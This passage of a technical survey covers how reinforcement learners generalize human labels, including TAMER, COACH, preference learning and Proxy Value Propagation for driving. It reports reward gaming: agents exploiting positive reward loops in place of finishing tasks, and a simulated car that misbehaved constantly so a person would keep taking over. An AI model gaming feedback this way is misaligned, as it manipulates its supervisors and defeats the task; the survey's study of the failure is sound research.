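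*Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Lyle, Rowland and colleagues, 2022) also explains this mathematically, by splitting the error in a table of values into smooth and jagged patterns. Monte Carlo training shrinks all of them at the same rate. TD shrinks a pattern at the rate 1 − γκ, where κ is 1 for an error that is the same in every state and −1 for an error that flips sign at every step. At γ = 0.99 the rates are 0.01 and 1.99, so the jagged error shrinks about 200 times faster than the uniform one. A network trained by TD therefore fits sharp local differences before the broad shape of the values, and Lyle and colleagues argue that this early phase discourages generalization.

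One experiment recorded how updating a network's prediction at each state changed its predictions at other states. On Atari games with frequent rewards, these updates affected other states less in trained networks than in networks with random weights. In networks trained without any reward, updates still affected many other states. Training with scarce human labels is probably closer to training without reward, so each label would change predictions at many other states, which could make those predictions more or less accurate.

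One remedy is to train a fresh network to copy the finished one, without bootstrapping. Lyle and colleagues copied policies for ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. After training on 10 levels, the copies did clearly better than the originals on new levels in five of the games. They also copied value functions on Atari, and those copies chose actions more consistently than the originals when noise changed the image. Copying makes values extend more smoothly to new states, but the copy inherits the original's mistakes, including any 1 that should have been a −1.

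### Larger critics, collapsed features and classification losses

Work from 2025 and 2026 puts less emphasis on the choice between TD and Monte Carlo and more on the network. In most realistic tasks, no two runs pass through exactly the same state, so TD can't join them at a shared state as it would in a table. Instead, the network has to generalize value from states in one run to similar states in another. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested how well networks do this in a grid world where an agent carries boxes to targets.

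In one test, training required two boxes to move while a third was already in place, and the evaluation required all three to move. Every state had appeared in training, and only the pairing of start and goal was new. Most methods performed well, including Monte Carlo methods, which have no explicit mechanism for combining runs. A larger critic narrowed the gap between training and test performance for both TD and Monte Carlo, and critic size mattered more than the choice between the two.

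In another test, agents practised moving boxes to an adjacent quarter of the board and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the TD method was almost perfect, while the Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. With four boxes, TD's success rate fell to zero. Agents often put a box down too early, creating an arrangement they had never seen in training, and neither type of method gave reliable guidance from there. The benchmark is a simple grid with sparse rewards, but the results fit the general pattern that values transfer well between familiar states and badly to unfamiliar ones.

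The result on size seems to conflict with the finding by Bengio and colleagues that larger networks had less interference under TD. But the 2025 study measured success on new tasks, while Bengio and colleagues measured the alignment of updates. The larger critics of 2025 also had a more modern design, with normalization and shortcut connections between layers, so size alone may not be what helped.

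A critic can also lose the ability to tell states apart. Researchers track this through the rank of its features, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. At low rank, the values of many states have to change together. In *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an ordinary deep Q-network playing a simplified version of the game Breakout took about 40 million steps to reach the rank that the paper's method kept throughout. According to the paper, higher rank early in training is linked to faster learning, but the experiments can't establish the cause.

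Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not*, found that collapse is less harmful than researchers had assumed. In a simulated running task, the system's returns rose even though more than three quarters of the critic's units had become inactive. On other tasks, the runs that failed were those whose values grew fast early on, and the share of inactive units did not predict these failures. Returns depend on the states that the system visits, so these results leave open whether a collapsed critic gives sensible values to states the system never visits.

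*A Markov Decision Process for Variable Selection in Branch & Bound* (2025) summarizes a 2024 finding by Farebrother and colleagues that critics work significantly better when trained with a classification loss than with squared error. The engineer divides the range of values into bins, the network gives each bin a probability, and the predicted value is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. In the version called HL-Gauss, the target is a small bell curve spread over neighbouring bins.

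*Start Classifying* (2026) applied HL-Gauss to a language model that solves mathematics problems. The model averaged 18.7% accuracy on five sets of competition problems with an HL-Gauss critic and 15.9% with a squared-error critic. With a critic whose targets put all the probability in a single bin, it averaged 14.9%, so the gain came from the smoothing and not just from having more outputs. The HL-Gauss critic's estimates of success were also better calibrated. Because γ and λ were both 1, the targets were final outcomes, so the experiment doesn't show whether HL-Gauss reduces bootstrapping errors.

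Using bins introduces what *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls projection bias. The basic classification loss discards a target's exact position within its bin, and more data can't recover it. The paper proposes a reformulated loss that keeps the position. Neither loss would help with state B, because even a perfectly calibrated fit to the label on A gives B a 1 if the two have the same features.

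### When similar features mean similar judgments

Whether B should inherit A's approval depends on whether the features record what the person was judging. Scarce labels can do little to shape features, so engineers often train them on something more plentiful, such as predicting what happens next. (Features can also come from a model pretrained on text or images.)

In *For SALE*, Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues (2023) trained features for simulated robots to predict the features of the next state. Performance dropped significantly when they also used the value function's errors to adjust those features, and adding reward prediction made little difference. The features that worked best were therefore not trained to represent reward. They can still work well with human labels when approval depends on where a state leads. For example, two points on opposite sides of a wall lead to different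 states, so predictive features separate them.

Features trained only to predict the next step work poorly for extending human labels when the person cares about something that doesn't affect what happens later. In the earlier example, an assistant sometimes guesses a figure in a report. If reports with guessed and checked figures both go straight to filing, the network can treat them as the same state. Fujimoto and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also giving the value function the original description of the state, and their results were poor without it. But this helps only if the description shows that the figure was guessed.

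They also found that larger feature sets could produce extremely high values for unfamiliar actions, and they limited each next-state estimate in the targets to the range of values seen in the data. This limit prevents extreme errors but wouldn't correct B, because its value of 1 is already within that range.

A label on B would correct its value, as long as B's features differ from A's. With the earlier features, (1, 0) for A and (0.8, 0.6) for B, weights of 1 and −3 give A its 1 and B its −1. The same weights give −1.8 to a third state with features (0.6, 0.8), so the label that fixed B also gave a state nobody has seen a lower value than any the person assigned. If A and B have identical features, they always share one value, and further labels can only shift it. To separate them, the engineer has to add a feature for whatever difference the person noticed.

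## Labels read as rewards: loops, discounting and advantage

In the corridor example, the person labelled only the last step, but people who train a system usually also approve good steps along the way. If the algorithm treats every approval as a reward, the value function adds them up, and collecting approvals can become worth more than finishing the task.

### TAMER and VI-TAMER

Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, ran six experiments on this problem. They built on TAMER, the system from the first section that takes the action it predicts the trainer will score highest. Because people react late, TAMER spreads each key press over the actions of the last fraction of a second, then fits its model of the scores, R̂(s,a), to the resulting labels.

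TAMER sets the discount factor γ to 0, so it doesn't bootstrap. This stops errors in one state's value from spreading to another's, but it also stops labels from spreading. The trainer has to teach the right action in each part of the task, because approval for reaching the goal doesn't raise the value of the actions that led there.

VI-TAMER learns R̂ in the same way but chooses actions by value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state in turn:

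V(s) ← max [R̂(s,a) + γ Σ T(s,a,s′)V(s′)]

The maximum is over actions and the sum is over next states. The designers supply T(s,a,s′), the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*. The system takes the action for which the bracket is largest. In the main experiments, a simulated robot moved through a grid of 30 squares, and VI-TAMER updated the value of every square about 40 times between moves. Its behaviour was therefore close to the best possible for the current reward model, so any failure came from the objective rather than slow learning. If the trainer pressed nothing, the step entered the model with a label of 0.

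### Loops that pay better than the goal

Suppose a robot can walk in a loop that earns an average reward of 0.5 per step. At γ = 0.99, walking it forever is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.99), or about 50. The shortest route to the goal in the grid takes 19 moves, and even with a reward of +1 for each move, it is worth only about 17 because the rewards stop when the episode ends. At γ = 1, the loop has infinite value, so no finite bonus for reaching the goal could make the route worth more. At γ = 0.7, the loop is worth only 1.7, less than the route's 3.3.

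Knox and Stone call such loops positive circuits. They are likely because people tend to give more positive than negative reward. In two earlier TAMER studies, 45 of 46 trainers did so in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Eight of the trainers were teaching Tetris to systems that played so poorly that they couldn't clear ten lines in a game.

Earlier projects had mostly avoided the problem by using low discount factors, apparently without anyone noticing the pattern. One project used a discount factor of 0.99, but its steps lasted 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted 13% as much as an immediate one.

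The first experiment used mountain car, a standard task in which a car must rock back and forth between two hills to build up enough speed to climb one. Knox and Stone took 19 reward models from people who had trained TAMER on it and ran a bootstrapping algorithm on each for 4,000 episodes, each capped at 400 steps. At γ = 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and at γ = 0.99, 18 did. All 19 systems collected more predicted human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so they were succeeding at the algorithm's objective. At γ = 1 they drove well at first and got worse with further training.

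Those trainers had trained a system that maximized only immediate reward, and they might have given different labels to one that also counted future reward. The second experiment therefore had people train VI-TAMER live in the grid, with the discount factor γ set to 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as γ rose. Each group had only seven to ten people, but success at γ = 0 was significantly higher, statistically, than at γ = 0.9 or γ = 1. Of the 42 reward models, 35 contained at least one positive circuit.

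Trainers seemed to adapt somewhat. At γ = 0.99 and above, most gave more punishment than reward, and one person in the 0.9 group remarked that only the punishment key had any effect. But half of the trainers who gave mostly punishment still created a loop.

Making every label negative would remove the loops. But then the system would learn to end the episode as soon as possible, even by failing, and the trainer could no longer mark which endings were good.

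### Making the task continue

Knox and Stone tried changing what happens at the goal. In an episodic task, the target for the last step is just its reward. In their continuing version, the robot reappears at the start when it reaches the goal, so the target becomes r + γV(start), which includes the approval expected after the goal.

This works because a constant bias in the labels, such as general generosity, doesn't affect choices in a task that never ends. Uneven generosity does matter, and the agent would still favor a loop that earns more approval per step than the route through the goal.

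With 20 to 23 trainers at each discount factor γ, success no longer fell steadily as γ rose. The group at γ = 0.99 had the highest rate of full success, though the differences among groups with γ below 1 were not significant. Knox and Stone describe this as the first successful case of a system learning from live human reward while giving weight to rewards far in the future.

They then tested whether the successful systems had learned more than the route itself, starting each one from ten squares off the shortest path, some of which it might never have visited. At γ = 0.99, 18 of 19 reached the goal from all ten, and success was lower at lower discount factors. When they blocked the usual route two squares below the goal, 9 of 19 systems at γ = 0.99 found another way, as did one of 14 at γ = 0.9 and one of 12 at γ = 1. No system trained below γ = 0.9 did.

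These results are direct evidence that bootstrapping can extend human labels to situations nobody judged. On an unlabelled square, TAMER can use little more than a slight resemblance to nearby squares, while VI-TAMER can compute which move leads back towards approval. The off-path test therefore doesn't show that the system had learned the goal, because it could succeed by returning to the approved path. The blocked-path test is better evidence of learning the goal, since the old route no longer worked, but more than half of the systems failed it. Systems trained at different discount factors may also have had different amounts of experience on the tested squares, and VI-TAMER had been given a map of where every move led.

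Larger tasks have too many states to update them all, so Knox and Stone tested a version that simulated possible futures from the robot's current position and mostly updated nearby squares. In the continuing task at γ = 0.99, it needed a median of 250 steps to reach the goal for the first time, compared with 70 for ordinary VI-TAMER. They suspect this is again because trainers give mostly positive labels. Every value starts at zero, so a square the system has updated looks better than one it hasn't, and the robot keeps returning to familiar squares. The trainer then gets no chance to label the squares near the goal. Starting with higher values would encourage exploration, but the robot would spend much of its time ignoring the trainer.

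The continuing version of mountain car, where updates were also local, did better than the episodic one at every γ of 0.3 or higher. Its performance still fell above γ = 0.7 and was especially poor above 0.9.

In the last experiment, the grid also had a pit closer to the start than the goal was. VI-TAMER again did best in the continuing task. In the episodic task, the version with local updates beat ordinary VI-TAMER, probably because the local version was worse at finding positive circuits. Knox and Stone recommend a γ near 0 for present applications, and for research they recommend continuing tasks with a high γ.

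### What people mean by approval

The loops would matter less if people stopped rewarding a system once it began to exploit them. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether they do. Participants taught virtual dogs to follow a four-step path into a house without entering a garden. Feedback ranged from a mild shock, scored −1, to a few treats, scored +1.

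In the first experiment, 39 people scored all 24 possible moves, each made by a different dog. Of these people, 36 gave feedback that contained a loop with a positive total reward. To avoid assuming that a treat exactly cancels a shock, the researchers counted a loop through the garden only if the same person had judged that a dog would prefer the loop's mix of scolding and praise to no feedback. One six-step loop, up the path and back through the garden, had an average total reward of 1.20.

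Most people either praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones, or praised any step onto the path, even a step backwards. Under the second pattern, a dog could earn praise by pacing back and forth. This doesn't fit the idea that people use praise as an incentive or as a simple signal of the correct action. Ho and colleagues suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" before teaching the whole task.

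The decisive experiment had 180 people train dogs that really learned. Some of the dogs maximized the sum of their rewards. Others treated feedback as evidence about the behaviour the trainer wanted, using Bayes' rule:

P(π\* | feedback) ∝ P(π\*) × Π P(fᵢ | sᵢ, aᵢ, π\*)

Here π\* is a candidate for the target behaviour, fᵢ is the feedback on move *i*, and Π is the product over all moves so far. A treat makes every candidate that includes the move more probable, but it has no value of its own for the learner to accumulate.

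People taught both kinds of dog to stay on the path, but only the dogs that interpreted feedback as evidence reliably learned to go into the house. The reward maximizers paced along the path collecting rewards. Ho and colleagues found no evidence that trainers cut those rewards in response. Trainers gave slightly higher rewards to the dogs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. A simulated trainer that praised only entering the house and punished mistakes succeeded with every algorithm, so the task was teachable. The main difference between the two kinds of dog remained when the researchers removed the dogs' random moves or showed children in place of dogs.

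This is hard to reconcile with the mostly negative feedback at high γ in the grid experiments. Those trainers may have been adapting to the algorithm or just watching worse behaviour. Either way, most of them did not find labels that worked as a reward function.

People also seem to take punishment as communication. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* that people expect a harmless punishment that communicates something to work as well as a harmful one.

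### COACH and the moving baseline

If approval is a comment on behaviour, it might mean "that was correct" or "that was better than usual". The scores for the virtual dog in the first section changed sign with the dog's history, which supports "better than usual". This is what an advantage measures. MacGlashan and colleagues based an algorithm called COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) on that reading.

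In actor-critic methods, the critic's TD error trains the policy, which is called the actor. With a correct value function, that error averages out to the action's advantage. COACH uses the person's feedback *f* in its place and has no critic:

θ ← θ + αf∇π(s,a)/π(s,a)

Here θ stands for the policy's weights and π(s,a) for the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and the policy doesn't change without feedback. There is no bootstrapping, because the person has already judged where the action leads.

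An example shows why advantage suits the way people teach. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the system nearly always takes the worst action, the middle one has an advantage of about 0.5 and deserves praise. Once the system nearly always takes the best action, the middle one has an advantage of about −0.5. Praise for the best action fades towards 0 as the system adopts it.

Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020) note in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that in several TAMER studies, people gave plenty of feedback early in training and very little later. Fatigue or a moving baseline could explain this decline equally well. In another experiment by Ho and colleagues, people praised a dog's correct steps less as it improved, but their feedback was still clearly positive after the dog had done the task perfectly for seven days in a row. A pure advantage would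 have been zero by then, so people's feedback appears to reflect both improvement and correctness.

Fading feedback can cause problems even at γ = 0. MacGlashan and colleagues used many quick rewards to train a small robot with TAMER to stay still when it saw a ball, and then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, but when they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. TAMER had been predicting a large reward for staying, and the single small reward lowered that prediction below the prediction for driving. Under COACH, any reward for staying makes staying more likely.

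COACH learned five behaviours on the same robot in under two minutes each, though the trainer was one of the researchers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapted COACH to learn from raw images in Minecraft.

COACH, however, relies on the labels being advantages. If a trainer gives true one-step rewards instead, COACH behaves as though γ were 1, regardless of the task's actual discount factor. Shah and colleagues proposed a variant, E-COACH, that discounts feedback by γ for each step since the start of the episode. They proved that E-COACH converges whether the feedback is a reward, an advantage or an indication of whether the action was correct.

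They also argue that Q-learning works when correctness labels are used as rewards. If correct actions score 1 and others 0, a system that always acts correctly earns 1 + γ + γ² + …, the most any behaviour can earn. This assumes that the task never ends. If four correct steps end it, they are worth 3.9 at γ = 0.99, while alternating forever between a correct step and a step back is worth about 50. A positive circuit therefore again earns more than finishing the task, even though every label is accurate.

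### Counting the future twice

Labels that already take the future into account are risky to bootstrap from. Suppose that in the corridor, at γ = 0.9, the person scores each forward step by how good the prospects are after it, and those forecasts are exactly right. The scores are then the correct values. If the system treats them as rewards and adds them up, it gets:

| Square | Correct value | Value when forecasts count as rewards |
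|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 3.28 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 2.92 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.43 |
| 4 | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Every forecast includes the same +1 at the exit, so the value of square 1 includes it five times, and square 1 looks like the best place to be. If the person also scores backward steps this way, moving back and forth between squares 5 and 4 is worth 8.5, while leaving is worth 1.

An advantage also includes future rewards, through Q(s,a), but it subtracts V(s). When actions have predictable results, the advantage of a step is r + γV(s′) − V(s). Summing these labels along a route, with the usual discounting, cancels the V(s′) in each one against the V(s) in the next, leaving the true return minus the value of the starting state. The same value is subtracted from every route that starts there, so the ranking of routes is still correct. In the corridor, a forward step has an advantage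 of 0 and a step back from square 5 has −0.19, so going back and forth loses reward.

The double counting disappears only if every label uses the same baseline and the trainer penalizes backward steps as fully as the formula requires. Real trainers don't reliably do either. Their baseline shifts as the system improves, so the terms in old and new labels no longer cancel. Even so, Shah and colleagues report that Q-learning often handles advantage feedback well, as it did in their ten-by-ten grid. They have no proof that it always will, because the labels and the policy each change in response to the other.

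### Advantage learned from preferences

The same problem arises with preferences between clips of behaviour, and this version of it matters for language models. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* analyses the case where people prefer the clip with less regret but the algorithm assumes they prefer the one with more reward. The algorithm then learns the optimal advantage, which measures how far each action falls short of the best one, and uses it as a reward function.

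Using a perfect estimate of the optimal advantage as the reward does no harm. The best action in every state has an optimal advantage of 0, so the most the system can collect from any state, its optimal value, is also 0. The Bellman equation becomes Q\*(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × 0, so bootstrapping adds nothing and the discount factor doesn't affect which action is best. Learning can be faster than with the true reward, because the immediate label contains everything needed to choose well.

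Comparisons between clips of equal length can't show whether a constant has been added to the reward for every step. Adding 0.1 to each step raises both totals equally, so it fits the preferences just as well, but it can give a positive total to a loop that previously earned nothing. If some loop has a positive total and there is no discounting, the system never finishes. If every loop has a negative total, the system always tries to reach an ending, whether or not the task should end.

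The paper compared two uses of the learned function in 1,080 runs on small grids with simulated preferences. One took the action with the highest estimated advantage, and the other summed the estimates as rewards. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the highest total around any loop correctly predicted which use did better. Treating advantages as rewards is therefore often harmless, which may help to explain why the usual method works as well as it does. When it does harm, the cause is an offset that the preferences don't determine.

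The paper suggests including clips that run past the end of the task, where every further step counts as 0. This gives the comparisons a fixed reference point, and it moved the highest estimated advantage in each state closer to 0, though not all the way. Choosing the action with the highest estimated advantage avoids the problem entirely, because adding the same constant to every estimate doesn't change which action ranks highest.

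When chatbot developers train a model on preferences between answers, they usually treat each answer as a separate decision, which in effect sets γ = 0 from one turn of the conversation to the next. This is hard to justify if the preferences express reward, because a conversation has later turns, but it is correct if they express advantage, because the person has already considered what the answer would lead to. The training code is the same in both cases, but the difference would matter if someone set γ above 0 and summed the scores over a whole conversation.

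### When the person's forecast is wrong

Advantage labels depend on what the person believes will happen next, and no choice of γ removes this weakness. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives the example of a robot looking for treasure on a grid. One clip shows it moving to the left edge, and the other shows it taking a longer walk towards the treasure. A person will prefer the first clip if they think the grid wraps around, so that leaving on the left brings the robot out near the treasure on the right. If the grid doesn't wrap around, a system that reads the label as an advantage and assumes the person knows the grid's layout will infer that the left edge is itself rewarding.

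They propose that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, which is the reward within the clip plus the person's own estimate of what will follow:

r₀ + r₁ + … + rₙ₋₁ + V(sₙ)

This is the n-step target from the second section without discounting, except that V now represents the person's beliefs. Fitting both *r* and V to the choices attributes the person's mistake about the grid to V and leaves *r* correct. In chess, a person who only wants to win may still prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. An algorithm that attributes this preference to reward learns to value capturing queens for its own sake, while one that attributes it to V learns that captures tend to lead to wins.

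Marklund and Van Roy prove that a reward function fitted in this way matches the person's goals, provided that a reward function can express those goals and that the person judges each clip by a consistent picture of the future, even if that picture is wrong. The method also recovers suitable rewards if people ignore what follows the clip. Fitting a reward-only or advantage model to people who do look ahead generally fails. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) instead tries to bring people's preferences closer to the model that the algorithm assumes.

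Once *r* and V are separate, the system can discard the person's V and compute new values from *r* and its own knowledge of what leads to what. Its bootstrapping then starts from the person's goals, and the reward no longer includes the person's forecasts.

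## Labels read as fixed values: learning from human interventions

A passenger who grabs the steering wheel is usually reacting to what they expect to happen next. Because their judgment already reflects expected outcomes, treating it as a fixed value instead of a reward avoids counting the future twice. Bootstrapping can still extend the judgment to steps nobody judged.

Peng, Mo and colleagues trained simulated cars this way in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (2025), using a method called Proxy Value Propagation (PVP) that they had first presented at a conference in 2023. A person watches the car drive and presses a button to take control. While the person drives, the system records both the person's action, a_h, and the action it would have taken, a_n, but the car carries out only a_h. The system stores steps without intervention separately, and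 training uses no reward.

### How a takeover becomes a value

Two losses, or measures of error that training reduces, shape the critic. The proxy value loss applies to the steps where the person was driving:

(Q(s,a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s,a_n) + 1)²

It pulls the value of the person's action towards +1 and that of the overruled action towards −1. The TD loss applies to every recorded step:

(Q(s,a) − γ max Q̂(s′,a′))²

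Here Q̂ is the target network. This is the squared TD error of Q-learning without the reward term. Setting every value to zero would make this error zero, so the approval and disapproval in the values come entirely from the person.

Suppose the car drives three steps alone and the person takes over at the fourth. With γ = 0.99, the setting Peng and colleagues used, the values are:

| Step | Action | Value |
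|---|---|---|
| 1 | Car's own | 0.970 |
| 2 | Car's own | 0.980 |
| 3 | Car's own | 0.990 |
| 4 | Person's | 1 |
| 4 | Overruled | −1 |

An unjudged action *k* steps before the takeover gets a value of γᵏ, which is 0.90 at ten steps and 0.37 at a hundred. In the main driving simulator, a hundred steps last ten seconds.

The +1 is less rigid than it looks in the table, because the TD loss also covers the person's steps and pulls the value of each one towards γ times the best value in the next state. In the middle of a takeover, that target is about 0.99, which is close to +1. At the last step before the person lets go, the target may be much lower, and the value settles somewhere between it and +1.

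### Why disapproval spreads less than approval

The −1 has no effect on steps 1 to 3, because their targets use the highest value in the next state, and any state with a −1 also has the person's +1. If the person had vetoed the action without showing a better one, an untried alternative worth 0 would still have kept the −1 out of the targets. A low value affects the previous step only when every action in the state has a low value. If the three possible actions in a state are worth −1, −0.8 and −0.5, the target for the step before it is −0.495.

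Disapproval can still reach other states through the network's shared weights. It may also spread to preceding states early in training. For driving, Peng and colleagues built PVP on TD3, which uses a separate policy network to choose the next action instead of taking an exact maximum. Until that network learns the correction, it may keep choosing the overruled action, whose −1 then enters the target.

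Because of the maximum, step 3 is worth 0.99 even though it may be the mistake that made the takeover necessary. If the car could have turned onto a clear road instead, with the next takeover a hundred steps away, that turn would be worth only 0.37. With a table of values, PVP would prefer the mistake, because its values measure how soon the car reaches a state where a person has shown it what to do. The trained cars needed less help over time, so this preference evidently didn't dominate, possibly because a swerve at step 3 resembles the overruled swerve at step 4 and a network therefore gives it some of the −1.

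### Results in two driving simulators

In MetaDrive, a simulator with heavy traffic and obstacles, Peng and colleagues tested the trained cars without human help on roads they hadn't seen. They compared PVP with a version that had no TD loss, with TD3 trained on the simulator's own reward, and with several methods that learn from takeovers. The best of these was intervention weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives extra weight to the person's. These are the results with keyboard control:

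| Method | Training steps | Share driven by the person | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVP | 40,000 | 37% | 0.857 |
| PVP without the TD loss | 40,500 | 34% | 0.220 |
| Intervention weighted regression | 45,000 | 79% | 0.465 |
| TD3 with the simulator's reward | 1,000,000 | 0% | 0.70 |

Removing the TD loss cut success by about three quarters, although the person drove for nearly as many steps. This is strong evidence that spreading the values matters, and that the critic learned too little about the rest of the road from the labels alone. The person's presence also made training much safer, with about 77 total crashes against about 1,740 for TD3. In testing without the person, however, PVP's cars crashed more often than TD3's, at 0.90 crashes per episode against 0.47.

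In CARLA, another driving simulator, PVP's success rate was 0.73. It fell to 0.266 when Peng and colleagues replaced the proxy value loss with the one from conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for offline data. Multiplying out the proxy value loss shows the difference:

Q(s,a_h)² + Q(s,a_n)² + 2[Q(s,a_n) − Q(s,a_h)] + 2

The CQL version keeps only the bracket, which always rewards a wider gap between the values of the two actions. It drops the squared terms, which stop the gap from growing once the values reach +1 and −1. Without them, the values became much larger and the two kinds of action were harder to tell apart. The person's extreme actions, such as pushing a control to its limit, also gained value without bound, and the car quickly learned to copy them.

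Success in CARLA fell to 0.33 when training ignored the steps the car drove alone. It fell to the same level when training stopped drawing equal numbers of examples from the person's driving and the car's. Takeovers become rare as the car improves, so without this balance most examples would come from the car's own driving.

These numbers probably make every method look better than it is, because Peng and colleagues tested many saved versions of each car and reported the best. They give standard deviations only for conditions they repeated, and neither the run without TD nor the run with the CQL loss has one. The gaps are probably too large to be due to chance, but their exact size is uncertain. PVP also used a lot of human effort, since a person drove for more than a third of the MetaDrive steps.

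### When takeovers earn a reward

A simpler design would give a reward of +1 for the person's action and −1 for the car's overruled action. Peng and colleagues explain that the −1 can't be used because a TD update requires the state that followed an action, and the car never carried out the overruled one. That leaves a reward of +1 for every step under human control. In a preliminary experiment, the car learned to misbehave constantly so that the person would keep driving.

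This is a positive circuit like those in the grid experiments, except that the person is part of the loop. At γ = 0.99, it has a value of 100. Under PVP, a long takeover has no more value than a short one, because each step has a value near 1 and PVP doesn't sum these values.

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found a way to reward takeovers without this problem. Their robots learn from a task reward, such as a mark of success, plus a bonus *b* for each step under human control. With a single critic, the step before a takeover would gain γb and the one before that γ²b, which reinforces the actions that made the person step in. They therefore trained two critics with these targets:

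Q_task: r + γQ_task(s′,a′)

Q_opt: r + b + γQ_task(s′,a′)

The policy learns from Q_opt. The estimate of future value comes from Q_task, which never includes a bonus, so the bonus raises the value of the person's action but not the value of anything before it. The method succeeded 10–50% more often than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

PVP can't simply adopt this split because it has no task reward. A critic trained without the person's +1 and −1 labels would be zero everywhere, so bootstrapping would have no values to spread.

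### Silence read as approval

Peng and colleagues assume that steps the person leaves alone match the person's preferences. Their losses give an unjudged step γ times the best value that follows, rather than a value of its own. Nothing lowers that value, so all three steps before the takeover in the example look good.

Evidence from real users makes this assumption doubtful. Teegavarapu and colleagues had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and scored its actions with a separately trained value function. The robot's actions just before a takeover scored about the same as its actions at other times. People tended to step in when recent progress was poor, after the value had levelled off or fallen for a while. A person may therefore have disliked a long run of steps that PVP would store as approved, and the action that receives the −1 may be no worse than those before it.

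The people's corrections were often poor too. In the same states, the fully trained robot's actions were worth at least as much as the person's. Teegavarapu and colleagues attribute much of this to different ways of doing the task, such as grasping an object from the left or the right. If a person who prefers the left overrules a good grasp from the right, PVP labels that grasp −1.

The absence of interventions can also leave the task undefined. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it whenever it descends too fast near the ground. A method that learned only to avoid interventions kept the lander away from the ground, where the supervisor never had a reason to stop it, so it never landed.

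How much a learner can infer from the absence of an intervention depends on which actions the supervisor would have stopped. If the supervisor stops every action except the best one, only the best policy avoids intervention. But if the supervisor stops only one bad action in one state, a huge range of policies avoids intervention, and a critic that receives −1 for each stop and 0 otherwise assigns them all a value of zero. Pronovost and colleagues choose among these policies by penalizing departures from an earlier policy, typically one trained by imitation. Their method uses bootstrapping and landed successfully, but it needs an earlier policy that already contains useful information about the task.

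PVP is less exposed to this failure because a person who takes over also shows the car what to do. The problem remains in long stretches without takeovers, where the person has shown nothing. *MILE* (2025) addresses these stretches more directly by modelling how a person decides whether to step in, so it can also learn from a decision not to.

### When the person is wrong

PVP assumes that the person always demonstrates desirable actions. Peng and colleagues write that suboptimal human behaviour will damage learning and refer to an appendix for support. The appendix contains no such experiment. It proves a limit on how many undesired actions the person and the car commit together during training, with later ones discounted:

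(κ + εψ)/(1 − γ)

Here κ is the share of steps on which the car does something undesired and the person doesn't intervene, ε is the person's error rate, and ψ is the share of steps on which the person intervenes. With κ = 0.01, ε = 0.02, ψ = 0.37 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 1.74, and missed mistakes account for 1 of that. Late in training, when the car has improved and the person intervenes less, ψ approaches zero and missed mistakes account for almost all of the limit.

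The theorem doesn't involve the value function, so it can't show how a bad label affects what the car learns. The losses suggest that the effect could be serious, because a mistaken +1 spreads backwards exactly as a correct one does and there is no reward to correct it.

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, supply a second source of information. A labeller looks at recorded behaviour and names a better action in some states, for at most 1% of all steps. The system also receives a rough reward written by the designer. Instead of fixing values at +1 and −1, they use a margin loss:

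max [Q(s,a) + l(a)] − Q(s,a_L)

The labeller's action is a_L, and the maximum is over all actions. The term l(a) is zero for a_L and a constant margin for every other action. The loss reaches zero once the value of a_L exceeds that of every other action by at least the margin. The label therefore determines which action ranks first, while the overall level of the values comes from the reward. Ordinary TD losses then spread information from both the label and the reward to other states, so this method bootstraps too.

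In the Atari game Boxing, with the larger of two label budgets, the method scored 61.5 and a simulated labeller scored 66.1. Learning from the rough reward alone scored 2.0, and an online method that learned from the corrections alone scored 25.0. A version of PVP adapted to these sparse labels scored 7.8, or 13.4 with the reward added. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to PVP's preset range of values, which can't adapt to different rewards, but that can't be the full explanation because PVP also did badly when there was no reward to conflict with the range. PVP may need more labels, or takeovers that show where the person's action leads.

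The rough reward also helped correct bad labels. The method still performed well when up to about a quarter of the corrections were random. With 500 labels from real people in Pong, it scored 7.83, compared with −11.26 for a system that only imitated them.

### Successors on robots

Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025), in *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, moved PVP from simulators to a delivery robot and a four-legged robot. They kept the +1 and −1 values and the reward-free TD loss, so the method still bootstraps. They also added a loss that trains the policy to imitate the person directly. Training took less than 15 minutes, including about seven minutes of human supervision.

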